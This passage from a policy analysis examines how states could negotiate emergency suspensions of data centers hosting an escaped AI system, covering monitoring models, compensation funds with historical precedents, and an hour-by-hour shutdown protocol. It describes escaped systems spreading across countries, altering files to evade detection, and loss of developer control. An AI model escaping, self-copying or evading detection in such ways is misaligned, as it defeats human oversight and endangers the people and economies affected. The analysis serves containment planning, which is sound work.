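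An AI agreement could give each side a snapback. If the requesting state broke the standstill, the host could resume its own training and collect the deposit. A short suspension would also be less vulnerable to a change of government than the Iran deal, which Trump inherited from Barack Obama.

But restarting is a poor threat if it would release the escaped system, because the requesting state knows the host would be endangering itself. Snapback should therefore apply to clean machines that the host has shut down as a precaution, or to training runs it has stopped under the standstill, and infected machines should stay off. A host whose machines are all infected has little to threaten with and would have to rely on deposits and other penalties.

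### Gan's model of the response window

How long such an agreement can last depends partly on how quickly a cheating state could gain a decisive advantage. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. The response window is the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the capacity to do research doubles only once a year. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops and the gap between them is G, the follower catches up in

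T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is now the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. (This simple version holds the speed of research constant.) Diffusion fades as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. In the full model, the follower therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

Suppose two countries agree to a 36-month pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Each would therefore cheat if no one were monitoring compliance.

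Monitoring changes this. If inspectors detect a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month and the response window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other side then restarts, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383/w

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 over racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires m times w to be at least 0.383, so the window w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

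At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up, so cooperation is possible. But the world keeps building data centers during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more compute, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year, drops below the 6.89-month limit at month 18.9, and reaches 5.7 months after two years.

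| Case | Shortest workable window (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

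Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure is the point where the planned pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

The equal-compute case is the most worrying for near rivals. The follower is still six months behind, but it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could begin only if monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, the shortest workable window is 3.45 months, so 4.4 months would be enough.

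These dates depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and monitoring cost, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The monitoring cost counts only resources, so the model leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The model also treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive win, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced AI first.

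### What the model implies for two to twelve weeks

Gan's results suggest that a short suspension needs much less monitoring than a long pause. Even a 12-week suspension lasts only about 2.8 months, well short of the 4.4 months in the equal-compute case, so a follower that cheated from the first day could not overtake a leader before the suspension ended. Compute would grow by about 5% in two weeks and 38% in 12 weeks, so the response window would shrink only modestly.

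Extensions could bring the danger back. If a 12-week suspension were extended by seven weeks, the follower with equal compute would have time to catch up. A limit on the total length therefore matters as much as the first expiry date.

A host that is already behind has a different worry, which is that the leader will use the time to get further ahead. The damage depends on when the halt happens, because progress in Gan's model speeds up as AI does more of the research. The full-speed path takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By its equations, a secret advance at the same speed would cover the following shares of that distance:

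| Length of secret advance | At the beginning of the path | At the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6% | 14% |
| 12 weeks | 4% | 48% |

Two weeks would therefore matter little early on, but 12 weeks near the end could be worth almost half the whole distance. A host that thinks the AI race is nearly over has good reason to reject a promise that would have satisfied it a year earlier.

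Monitoring designed for a long pause would probably miss such an advance. At the lowest detection rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's agreement, inspectors would have a 1.5% chance of detecting it within two weeks and about an 8% chance within 12 weeks. The requesting state would need to keep detailed records for inspectors to examine afterwards and leave its deposit at risk until they finished.

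The threat to restart may also fail to deter cheating when the danger is greatest. Gan's base payoffs use a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the simulated scenario the chance is 80%, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join the race. No amount of monitoring could then deter cheating for the first 6.1 months, which is longer than the whole suspension. Deterrence would have to come from other penalties, such as a forfeited deposit.

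### Plan A and the threat to destroy compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and co-written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a more drastic answer to the growth of compute. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would ban rapid, automated AI research, publish their methods, and let other companies and countries catch up. If the deal collapsed, they would destroy the data centers built since it began, so that neither could race faster than before.

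80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to deter the United States and China from exploiting a pause. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's chips. Each could also build new data centers where its rival could destroy them without killing people, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

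Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centers. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress five times faster, a burst that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A victim of cheating would have very little time to decide. It would also lose its own data centers to retaliation if it destroyed the cheat's, so it might prefer to race.

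I'd put this objection in Gan's terms: a penalty deters only if the victim would rather impose it than put up with the breach.

 A short suspension avoids the worst of this problem, because compute grows so little in two weeks that nobody needs to destroy anything.

Plan A also leaves open how the two governments would settle disputes before using the switch. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government would be unlikely to give a rival such power over its economy without a dispute procedure, and that the rival might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation. An emergency suspension needs a clearer procedure, since the two sides could easily disagree on day 13 about whether the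 danger had passed.

### How the restrictions end

Governments have to choose between ending the pause on a fixed date and tying its end to the danger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares these options for a long-term limit on the compute used to train AI. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive before anyone has dealt with the risk. Developers can also use the wait to prepare for a burst of activity afterwards. A condition based on progress in safety tracks the risk better, but experts don't yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

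Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

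Those periods are far too long for an emergency, but the structure could work. The suspension might expire after 14 days, with extensions of a week at a time if the host agreed, up to 12 weeks. A joint technical team could advise on each extension. If the requesting state breached the agreement, the host could give 24 hours' notice before restarting, which would give the requesting state a chance to correct a mistake without leaving the host exposed for long.

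Automatic expiry protects the host from an endless shutdown, but it would also let the escaped system run again if copies remained on the host's machines. The agreement could release every machine on the expiry date except those on which the joint team, including the host's own experts, had found a copy. The host would get most of its compute back on time, and the requesting state could not keep the other machines switched off merely by claiming that they held copies.

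## Compensation for economic losses

Guarantees limit what others can gain from a pause, but while the host's data centers are off, they earn nothing and their customers lose service. To win consent with compensation alone, the requesting state would have to pay $35 billion to the skeptical host in the worked example, but only $9 billion to the host that suspected planted evidence.

If a leading AI company had annualized revenue of $50 billion, a two-week suspension would cost it about $1.9 billion in sales, or $137 million a day. Its net loss would be slightly smaller because idle chips use hardly any electricity, but it would still owe rent and salaries. Its customers could lose far more, because a bank that pays a few thousand dollars a day for an AI service may have built a whole department around it.

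The idle machines account for much less. If the host closes sites with 50,000 chips that would each have rented for $2 an hour, two weeks of lost rent comes to about $34 million. The size of the bill therefore depends mostly on whose losses the compensation covers.

### Four ways to compensate a host

| Form | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of proven losses | Requesting state or a shared fund | Data center operators and their customers, usually through the host government | An audited claim | Months or years |
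| Parametric payout | A fund, or investors who put up the money beforehand | Host government | A measurement, such as a site's power use staying near zero for 24 hours | Days |
| Help in kind | Cloud companies in the requesting state or a third country, at their governments' expense | Customers who lost service | A request from an eligible customer | Hours or days, if contracts and spare chips are ready |
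| Lasting benefits | Leading AI states and companies | Host government and its public | Joining an agreement and continuing to comply | Years |

Repaying proven losses is the most accurate form of compensation, but also the slowest, because someone has to check the claims. A parametric scheme pays as soon as a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without anyone assessing actual losses. For an AI suspension, the inspectors' power readings could trigger the payout. But a data hall that runs hospital software can draw the same power as one that generates advertisements, even though their losses differ, so the payout would be too small for some hosts and too large for others.

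Help in kind would mostly mean replacement compute, or time on someone else's chips. It prevents losses instead of repaying them, and a hospital would rather have its software back than receive a payment next year. Finding a supplier is difficult because the requesting state may have halted many of its own machines, and the host may not want its patients' records on a rival's servers. A third country would be more acceptable, but it would need chips to spare.

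Who receives compensation affects who supports the suspension. The host government decides whether to suspend, but it may keep a payment meant for others. American poultry farming had a similar problem. Many farmers raise birds that belong to a large company, and when the government paid for flocks it had ordered destroyed, the money went to the company. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture began splitting payments between owners and contract growers. AI companies often rent their data centers, so a compensation fund would need a similar rule for landlords, tenants and customers.

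### Article 50 and the Gulf crisis

Sanctions are the closest precedent for compensating states that bear the cost of a collective security measure. When the UN Security Council orders sanctions, the target's neighbors lose trade. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state with "special economic problems" of this kind the right to consult the Council about a solution, but doesn't promise it any money. In 1967 Portugal, which then ruled Mozambique, asked for compensation for the territory's losses from sanctions on Southern Rhodesia. The Council took no specific action, according to the United Nations' *Economic assistance to States affected by the implementation of the Security Council* (1993). By contrast, the Council sent a mission to Zambia in 1973 to assess the country's needs, and donors fully covered that year's capital costs, though later aid fell short.

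The largest test came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Twenty-one states invoked Article 50 and put their losses at more than $30 billion. A Council committee examined each case and appealed to donors, but in March 1991 the states complained that these appeals had "not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs". According to United Nations records, some members still denied in 1997 that Article 50 gave any right to compensation, and Viet Nam was still asking for a relief fund in 1999.

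Much larger sums went through the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which the United States set up outside the UN and the US Treasury staffed and chaired. By November 5, 1990, three months after the sanctions began, donors had committed about $10.4 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1990). By January 1991, pledges totaled $13.4 billion, payable by the end of that year. Hansard (1991) lists $8.8 billion from the Gulf states, $2 billion from Japan and $2.6 billion from others.

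Egypt, Jordan and Turkey were to receive $10.5 billion of this, which left $2.9 billion for every other country. Egypt and Turkey had not even invoked Article 50. But Egypt had sent troops to the coalition, Turkey had closed Iraq's oil pipeline, and the Bush administration feared that the embargo would fail without aid to these states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo*. Donors evidently gave more weight to a country's usefulness than to its losses. A host with a data center that the escaped system depended on could expect similar priority, while a less important host might lose just as much and receive no compensation.

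It's hard to tell how much the money increased compliance. Turkey shut the pipeline within days of the invasion, long before the group pledged any aid, so the aid may have helped Turkey keep it shut but did not persuade Turkey to shut it. Jordan received aid and kept importing Iraqi oil.

Pledged aid also took time to arrive. MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) reports that Saudi Arabia was slow to pay what it had promised to states hurt by the embargo. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also wrote off $6.6 billion of Egypt's debts, some of which Egypt would never have repaid. The European Community did not decide how to divide $685 million until the war had begun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*, Egypt and Turkey got $240 million each and Jordan got $205 million, but Turkey would have to repay its share, without interest.

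### Inflated claims

A government that reports its own losses to a donor has an incentive to exaggerate them. In September 1990, ministers from Egypt, Jordan, Turkey and Tunisia announced official estimates of what the Gulf crisis would cost them. MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) considered these the most reliable government figures so far, but noted that the totals for Egypt and Jordan were much higher than earlier ones. The increase doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, since the crisis was still unfolding, but a donor couldn't have told from the totals alone whether expected losses had grown or been exaggerated.

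Independent assessment is the usual remedy. The United Nations report on Article 50 recommends counting losses that result directly from the sanctions separately from those caused by the wider crisis. Assessors should subtract what a country saves, such as the cost of imported materials for goods it can no longer export. They should also focus on the first six to twelve months, because after that the country may have found other buyers.

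For an AI suspension, assessors would subtract savings on electricity and the value of postponed orders from the losses. Separating direct losses from indirect ones would be harder. If a port's software failed on the day of the shutdown, the cause might be the shutdown or the rogue system's attack on the port. Assessors would also need to see contracts and revenue figures, which the host's companies would prefer to keep from foreign competitors.

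A good assessment needn't take years. The French official Jean Ripert finished a detailed report on Jordan's losses in October 1990, within a month of the Council deciding to have them assessed. That is fast for a whole economy but too slow for the host to know what it will receive before a two-week suspension ends.

Penalties can discourage inflated claims even if auditors miss many of them. Suppose a host adds a false $1 billion to its claim. If auditors catch it, it loses the extra billion and pays a fine of k billion. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when

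p > 1/(1 + k)

Auditors must catch more than half of all inflated claims if the fine equals the false claim (k = 1), but a quarter is enough if the fine is three times as large. Few governments would pay such a fine willingly, so a fund would have to hold back part of each payment until the audit was over.

A cap on payments protects the fund from insolvency but does little to prevent exaggerated claims, since a host with small losses can still claim up to the cap. A host whose losses exceed the cap has to bear the rest, which gives it a reason to refuse a suspension.

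### Carelessness and concealment

Compensation can also change what people do before an emergency. People take less care to avoid a loss if someone else will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard. But if the payment is too low, people hide the problem instead. Governments that pay farmers for culled poultry have had to deal with both.

Early in its 2004 bird flu outbreak, Vietnam compensated farmers for only about 10 to 15% of a bird's market value. A farmer with a sick flock could make more money by selling the birds quickly, which spread the disease. Vietnam later raised the rate to about half. In 2006 the World Bank and other international agencies recommended paying 75 to 90% of market value, and never more than 100%.

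The United States pays the full value of live birds it orders destroyed. Between early 2022 and late 2024 it spent about $1.25 billion on these payments and related compensation. In that time, bird flu struck 67 commercial farms at least twice. Some were probably just unlucky, since wild birds carry the virus. But in December 2024 the Department of Agriculture decided to require previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit before they could claim for a later infection.

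Britain rewards early reporting in another way. It pays for birds that are healthy when the cull begins but nothing for those already sick or dead, so a farmer who waits loses money as the disease spreads. A fund for AI suspensions could likewise pay full rates for machines that a host shuts down as a precaution before the AI system reaches them, and less for machines it has already reached.

Partial cover, in which the fund repays only a share of the loss, can't solve both problems. Suppose a shutdown would cost a data center operator $2 billion, and a security upgrade costing $30 million a year would lower the annual chance of a shutdown from 3% to 1%. The upgrade saves an average of 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million a year, so an uninsured operator would buy it. If the fund covers 80% of losses, the upgrade saves the operator only $8 million a year, so the operator skips it. The upgrade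 is worthwhile for the operator only if the fund covers no more than 25% of losses.

Now suppose the operator notices signs of an escaped system. If it reports them, the authorities will close the site. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that they will find out, close the site anyway, refuse compensation and fine the operator $1 billion. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of 0.3 × $3 billion = $900 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the fund covers more than 55% of the $2 billion loss, so a single compensation rate cannot meet this condition and also stay below 25%.

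The solution is to pay generously, but only to operators who took precautions. If the fund covers 80% of losses for operators with the upgrade and nothing for those without it, a careful operator has expected costs of $34 million a year, including the upgrade, compared with $60 million for a careless one. The careful operator also has good reason to report, since a shutdown would cost it only $400 million after compensation. This works only if someone checks the security beforehand, and few hosts would let a foreign fund do that without an existing agreement.

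### Staged refusal

A host that would have complied for free may at first refuse, just to see what it is offered. If it succeeds, other hosts will learn to do the same. Worse, a government might tolerate dangerous systems because it expects someone to pay for their removal.

Something similar happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste in refrigerant manufacturing. Under UN carbon-trading rules, factories could earn valuable credits by destroying it. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that plants in Russia had increased their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying more of them.

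Fixed rates, agreed before anyone knows which state will be the host, would leave less to bargain over. The rate could also fall with each day of delay, so that the host would lose money by waiting for a better offer. However, a requesting state facing a catastrophe would probably pay more than the fixed rate if the host held out, and the host would know it. Fixed rates work better if the money comes from a fund that has no authority to raise its offer.

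### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were designed to pay quickly by setting the terms in advance. In 2017 it sold investors $320 million of them. The investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if a serious outbreak met certain conditions, and that money would go to poor countries fighting the disease. Nobody would have to argue about losses, because the conditions were based on public figures such as the number of deaths.

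The conditions turned out to be too strict. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but triggered no payout, because the rules also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19, the rules required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak, minimum numbers of deaths, and continued growth in cases. The bank announced in April 2020 that the conditions had been met, by which time the disease had spread around the world. The bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million, which the bank divided among 64 of the world's poorest countries. The bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds.

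The bonds paid late because payment depended on measured damage, which takes time to appear. An AI fund could avoid this delay by basing payment on compliance. An inspector can confirm within a day that a site has shut down, whether or not the escaped system has hurt anyone yet. Compliance would also be harder to dispute than a death toll, but the fund would pay for false alarms. That is probably justified, since the host has to shut down before anyone knows for certain how bad the danger is.

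### The Multilateral Fund

The best-known example of paying countries to stop doing something dangerous is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Developing countries agreed to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, and richer countries promised to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of doing so. The treaty text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 10*, sets out the rules. Richer members contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and majorities among both donors and recipients, so neither group can impose terms on the other.

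"Incremental" means the extra cost of complying, minus any savings. UNEP's *Annex IV* lists new equipment, patents and retraining as eligible costs. It also lists productive capacity that a country retires early or leaves in "enforced idleness", which is close to what an AI host would claim for. The fund's committee can set cutoff dates for such capacity, which stops a country from building a factory to be paid for closing it, and the same rule would suit data centers.

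By 2025, members had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It says these payments helped developing countries completely phase out several classes of chemicals. China closed its factories for two of them, CFCs and halons, almost three years early (World Bank, 2013).

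China's next agreement shows how the fund controls its payments. In 2013 the fund offered China up to $380 million to end production of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, by 2030. (UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* gives $385 million.) According to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), China would get $95 million over the first four years, and the fund would verify China's progress before paying more. The factories could not switch to making HCFCs for uses the treaty did not control. Any interest China earned on the money would reduce later payments.

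But payment did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2013, although the world was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. More than half of the increase came from China. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes an undercover investigation in which the Environmental Investigation Agency, an activist group, found Chinese foam makers using the banned chemical. The group suggested that new rules had made the legal substitute more expensive. Japan's delegate warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if production was continuing.

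China first called the group's accusations baseless, then inspected more than 1,000 companies and admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". Emissions fell sharply. Yang attributes the earlier emissions to a failure of enforcement against small firms, not a government plan to cheat. The fund has since begun paying for detection too, with $9.25 million for regional pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*.

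Continued production of a banned gas eventually leaves traces in the air, but a copy of an AI model on a hidden drive leaves none. A fund that paid a host to delete a model would therefore be much less likely to find out that somebody had kept it.

The sums are also on a different scale. Pledges to the fund since 1991 average about $147 million a year, only slightly more than an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in a day. Kaur reports in *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund* that members agreed to a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but even that would replace only about a week of the company's revenue. Scher (2025) makes a similar point in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* by comparing a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. That comparison mixes a market's size with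 a company's value, and Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry.

### What AI proposals offer

Existing AI proposals mostly offer lasting benefits for joining an agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty would give members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer members would get technical assistance, and richer ones would share the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and face import bans on their AI services. If they pursued superintelligence, they could face sabotage.

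These inducements target smaller states. MIRI's team expects the United States and China to join early and pay for much of the groundwork, so it doesn't say what would compensate either of them for a shutdown. Still, in an emergency, the supervised clusters would be a good place to run a hospital's software while its usual data center was closed, because inspectors would already be watching what the chips did.

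*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a wider range of benefits. Leading states and companies could share the resources used to build AI, such as chips and data, or give cheap access to finished systems. They could also share the money that AI earns, for instance through a tax, a global fund or a promise by companies to donate profits above a very high threshold. Any of these benefits could be conditional on a country's cooperation on safety.

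A reluctant host can spend cash on whatever it needs. Access to AI systems is quicker to provide but easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that comes to rely on promised benefits could become more vulnerable if the provider breaks its promise. Governments have a poor record with such promises. In 2023, for example, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

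Sharing chips or technology could also make a race worse. A country that is behind may decide it can win if the sharing brings it closer to the leader. This is a particular problem for an emergency suspension, because the requesting state wants the host to stop its AI systems and is unlikely to want to compensate it with the means to build better ones.

None of these proposals sets out contributions, triggers and payment rates for a fund for emergency AI suspensions, and no detailed plan appears to exist elsewhere. The older cases suggest a two-part design. The fund could pay a fixed daily amount for each idle chip as soon as inspectors confirmed the shutdown. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost $2.4 million a day for 50,000 chips. The fund would later pay audited claims for customers' losses, covering most of the loss if the operator had met agreed security standards.

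The second part would be far more expensive. If a suspension costing $15 billion had a 2% chance of happening in any year, it would cost the fund $300 million a year on average. But if one happened, the fund would need the whole $15 billion at once, so its members would have to guarantee that they could provide it at short notice.

### Whether money can move a major power

Some of a major power's reasons for refusing are economic. Its cloud companies will complain to ministers about lost sales, and promising to compensate them could weaken domestic opposition. The host that suspected planted evidence would agree to a suspension for $9 billion, less than donors pledged during the Gulf crisis. Great powers have accepted foreign money to close factories, as China did in its HCFC agreement. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear program in 2013 partly in exchange for sanctions relief.

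An offer of money might even make the warning more believable, because a state that had invented the danger would be paying billions for a trick that might not work. But it would still pay if it expected to gain more than that by stalling its rival, so a suspicious host may see a generous offer as a sign of how much the other side stands to gain from the pause.

The case against compensation is stronger when the host fears losing its position. HCFCs were never a source of military or political power, and China had substitutes for them. If a host believes its rival could use the pause to gain a decisive lead, it may value that loss at $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. A 30% chance of such a loss has an expected cost of $300 billion, so the skeptical host would want $305 billion to comply. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might not accept any amount.

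The requesting state may be just as reluctant to pay. The skeptical host in the original example wants $35 billion, which would buy nearly 1.2 million H100s at about $30,000 each. That is more AI chips than the requesting state owned in the example of unequal compute. Few American politicians would vote to send China that much money during an AI race. Other forms of payment, such as debt relief or lower tariffs, would be less provocative, but they would still free up money that the host could spend on chips.

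Compensation looks more practical once other measures have reduced the host's fear. If a matching halt and inspections lowered the chance of exploitation from 30% to 10%, the skeptical host's costs would fall from $45 billion to $25 billion. It would still believe the danger was only 5% likely, but $15 billion would now be just enough to win its consent. That equals its direct cost of suspending, so the requesting state would be repaying a loss and no longer have to put a price on the host's international standing.

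## Protocols agreed before an emergency

Matching halts, guarantees and payments take time to negotiate, and an escaped AI system may leave very little. Governments could agree beforehand on a protocol that sets out who calls whom, what evidence the requesting state must send, how long the host has to answer, who switches off the machines, and when they come back on.

States may also consent more readily in advance, because none yet knows whether it will be requesting a suspension or receiving the request. An AI system that escapes next year could start in California and spread to Guizhou, or the other way round. A rule that makes refusal difficult would help a state if it were making the request and hurt it if it were receiving one.

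Suppose that complying leaves a host $35 billion worse off, like the skeptical host in the worked example. Suppose also that the requesting state thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that the host's shutdown would then avert a fifth of a $1,000 billion harm. The host's compliance is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = $100 billion to the requesting state. A state that is equally likely to be in either position gains an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 35 = $32.5 billion per emergency from a protocol that everyone obeys. It still gains on average if its chance of being the host is below 100/135, or about 74%.

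Some states can guess which role they will have. A country that rents out data centers but develops few AI models would probably be the host nearly every time, so it might join only if the protocol came with prefunded payments. The United States and China are less able to guess, because both have many models that could escape and many data centers that could host escaped models.

### Refusing on the day

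A state that has signed a protocol can still refuse to comply in an emergency. By then it knows it is the host, and complying still costs it $35 billion more than it gains. If it refuses, other states may not honor the protocol when it needs their help, so it could lose the $32.5 billion it would expect from each later emergency. With a discount rate of 5% and a chance λ of an emergency each year, those later benefits are worth about λ × $32.5 billion/0.05 today. That exceeds the $35 billion net cost of complying only if λ is above 5.4%, or about one emergency every 18 or 19 years. A government that expects at most one loss of control in its lifetime therefore has little to lose by refusing.

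A protocol therefore can't do much to bind a host that badly wants to refuse, but it can help one that is close to agreeing, partly by saving time. If the share of the harm that a shutdown could avert halved every two days as the system spread, a host persuaded by a joint finding of danger would no longer find suspension worthwhile after about 57 hours. Without a protocol, two governments could spend that long deciding who should attend the first call.

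Preparation can also reduce the harm a shutdown causes. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize drastic containment if they know the harm will be manageable. For example, a health minister has one less reason to object if hospitals have practiced working for a week without their AI software.

### An hour-by-hour protocol

The timetable below shows how a protocol could work for a system that has reached a few data centers. The times are illustrative.

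| Time | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Alert, with a provisional severity level | Requesting state's duty officer |
| Hour 1 | Acknowledgment over a second channel | Host's duty officer |
| Hour 6 | Evidence package | Requesting state's experts |
| Hour 8 | Temporary isolation of suspect data halls | Host's operators |
| Hour 24 | Decision on a full suspension | A named official in the host government |
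| Hour 30 | Shutdown complete | Host's operators |
| Hours 30 to 72 | Inspection | Neutral or mixed team |
| Day 7 | Review | Both governments, advised by the joint technical team |
| Day 14 | Restart of clean machines | Host's operators |

The alert should be a short form in which the sender states what has escaped, where it seems to be running and what the requesting state wants. It has to go out before the sender is certain, so the form should let the sender indicate what is in doubt.

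Both states then need to rate the incident on the same severity scale. They could use Gruetzemacher's classes. A Class 0 incident, confined to one data center, would require only an exchange of information, and a Class 1 incident would start the host's 24-hour clock. If the two states disagreed about the class, the higher rating could apply to the brief isolation and the host's rating to anything longer.

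The evidence package should let the host investigate independently. It could include the network addresses the system has contacted and cryptographic hashes of its files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, so the host's engineers could search for exact copies without receiving the model. This search would miss a system that had altered its files, so the package should also describe the system's behavior, such as the accounts it creates. The joint technical team would start work on the host's machines at the same time.

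At hour 24, the host can agree, agree in part, or refuse and give its reasons. Silence should count as refusal, so that the requesting state knows by then whether it needs another plan. The protocol should name the official who decides and at least two deputies, because the official may be unreachable when a crisis begins.

If the host agrees, its operators first cut the network links. They then copy the machines' working memory, which may show what the system was doing and is lost when the power goes off. After making the copy, they shut the machines down and seal the breakers.

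The review on day 7 would cover what the search had found and whether the requesting state was keeping its own promises. Under the expiry terms, the machines cleared by the team would restart on day 14. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until someone verifies that the threat is gone. In a data center, that could mean restarting one hall at a time with limited outside connections.

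### The host's own operators

In this timetable, only the host country's own engineers switch systems off. They know the building and work under the host's laws, so they would probably be faster than outsiders, but the main benefit is political. A president can more easily defend an order to a domestic company than the arrival of a foreign team. Chinese officials, for example, could carry out a suspension under their own national emergency plan.

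The host could also announce the suspension as its own decision, and the requesting state would keep its request secret at least until the danger had passed. To help settle the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet government kept the promise secret. The missiles were gone by the following April, and Kennedy avoided the embarrassment of publicly trading them away.

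A small political cost can change a state's decision when the other costs and benefits are nearly equal. The host that suspected planted evidence would accept a reciprocal suspension that brought it $36 billion in benefits and $35 billion in costs. If a public demand from its rival added $2 billion in political cost, the host would refuse.

A quiet request has drawbacks, because other countries may need to know that the system has spread and the host's customers will want an explanation. The two governments could draft a public statement in advance that gives the technical facts and leaves out which government contacted the other. The requesting state would also have to avoid claiming credit, which may be hard for a leader who wants to look decisive.

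### Which incidents should count

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

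Three kinds of incident warrant escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the copying of a model's weights out of its developer's systems, and a developer's loss of control. Gomez and colleagues justify early escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its results. An escaped system could easily meet all three conditions. Its developer might notice that the weights had been copied but be unable to see what the copies were doing abroad.

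Current laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A company whose dangerous model was stolen would therefore have no duty under that provision to report the theft until it caused such harm.

Gomez and colleagues also group incidents that share a root cause. If an escaped system broke into 40 small companies in a dozen countries, each break-in might look too minor to report, but together they would show that the system was spreading. European banking rules already require firms to group related computer failures this way.

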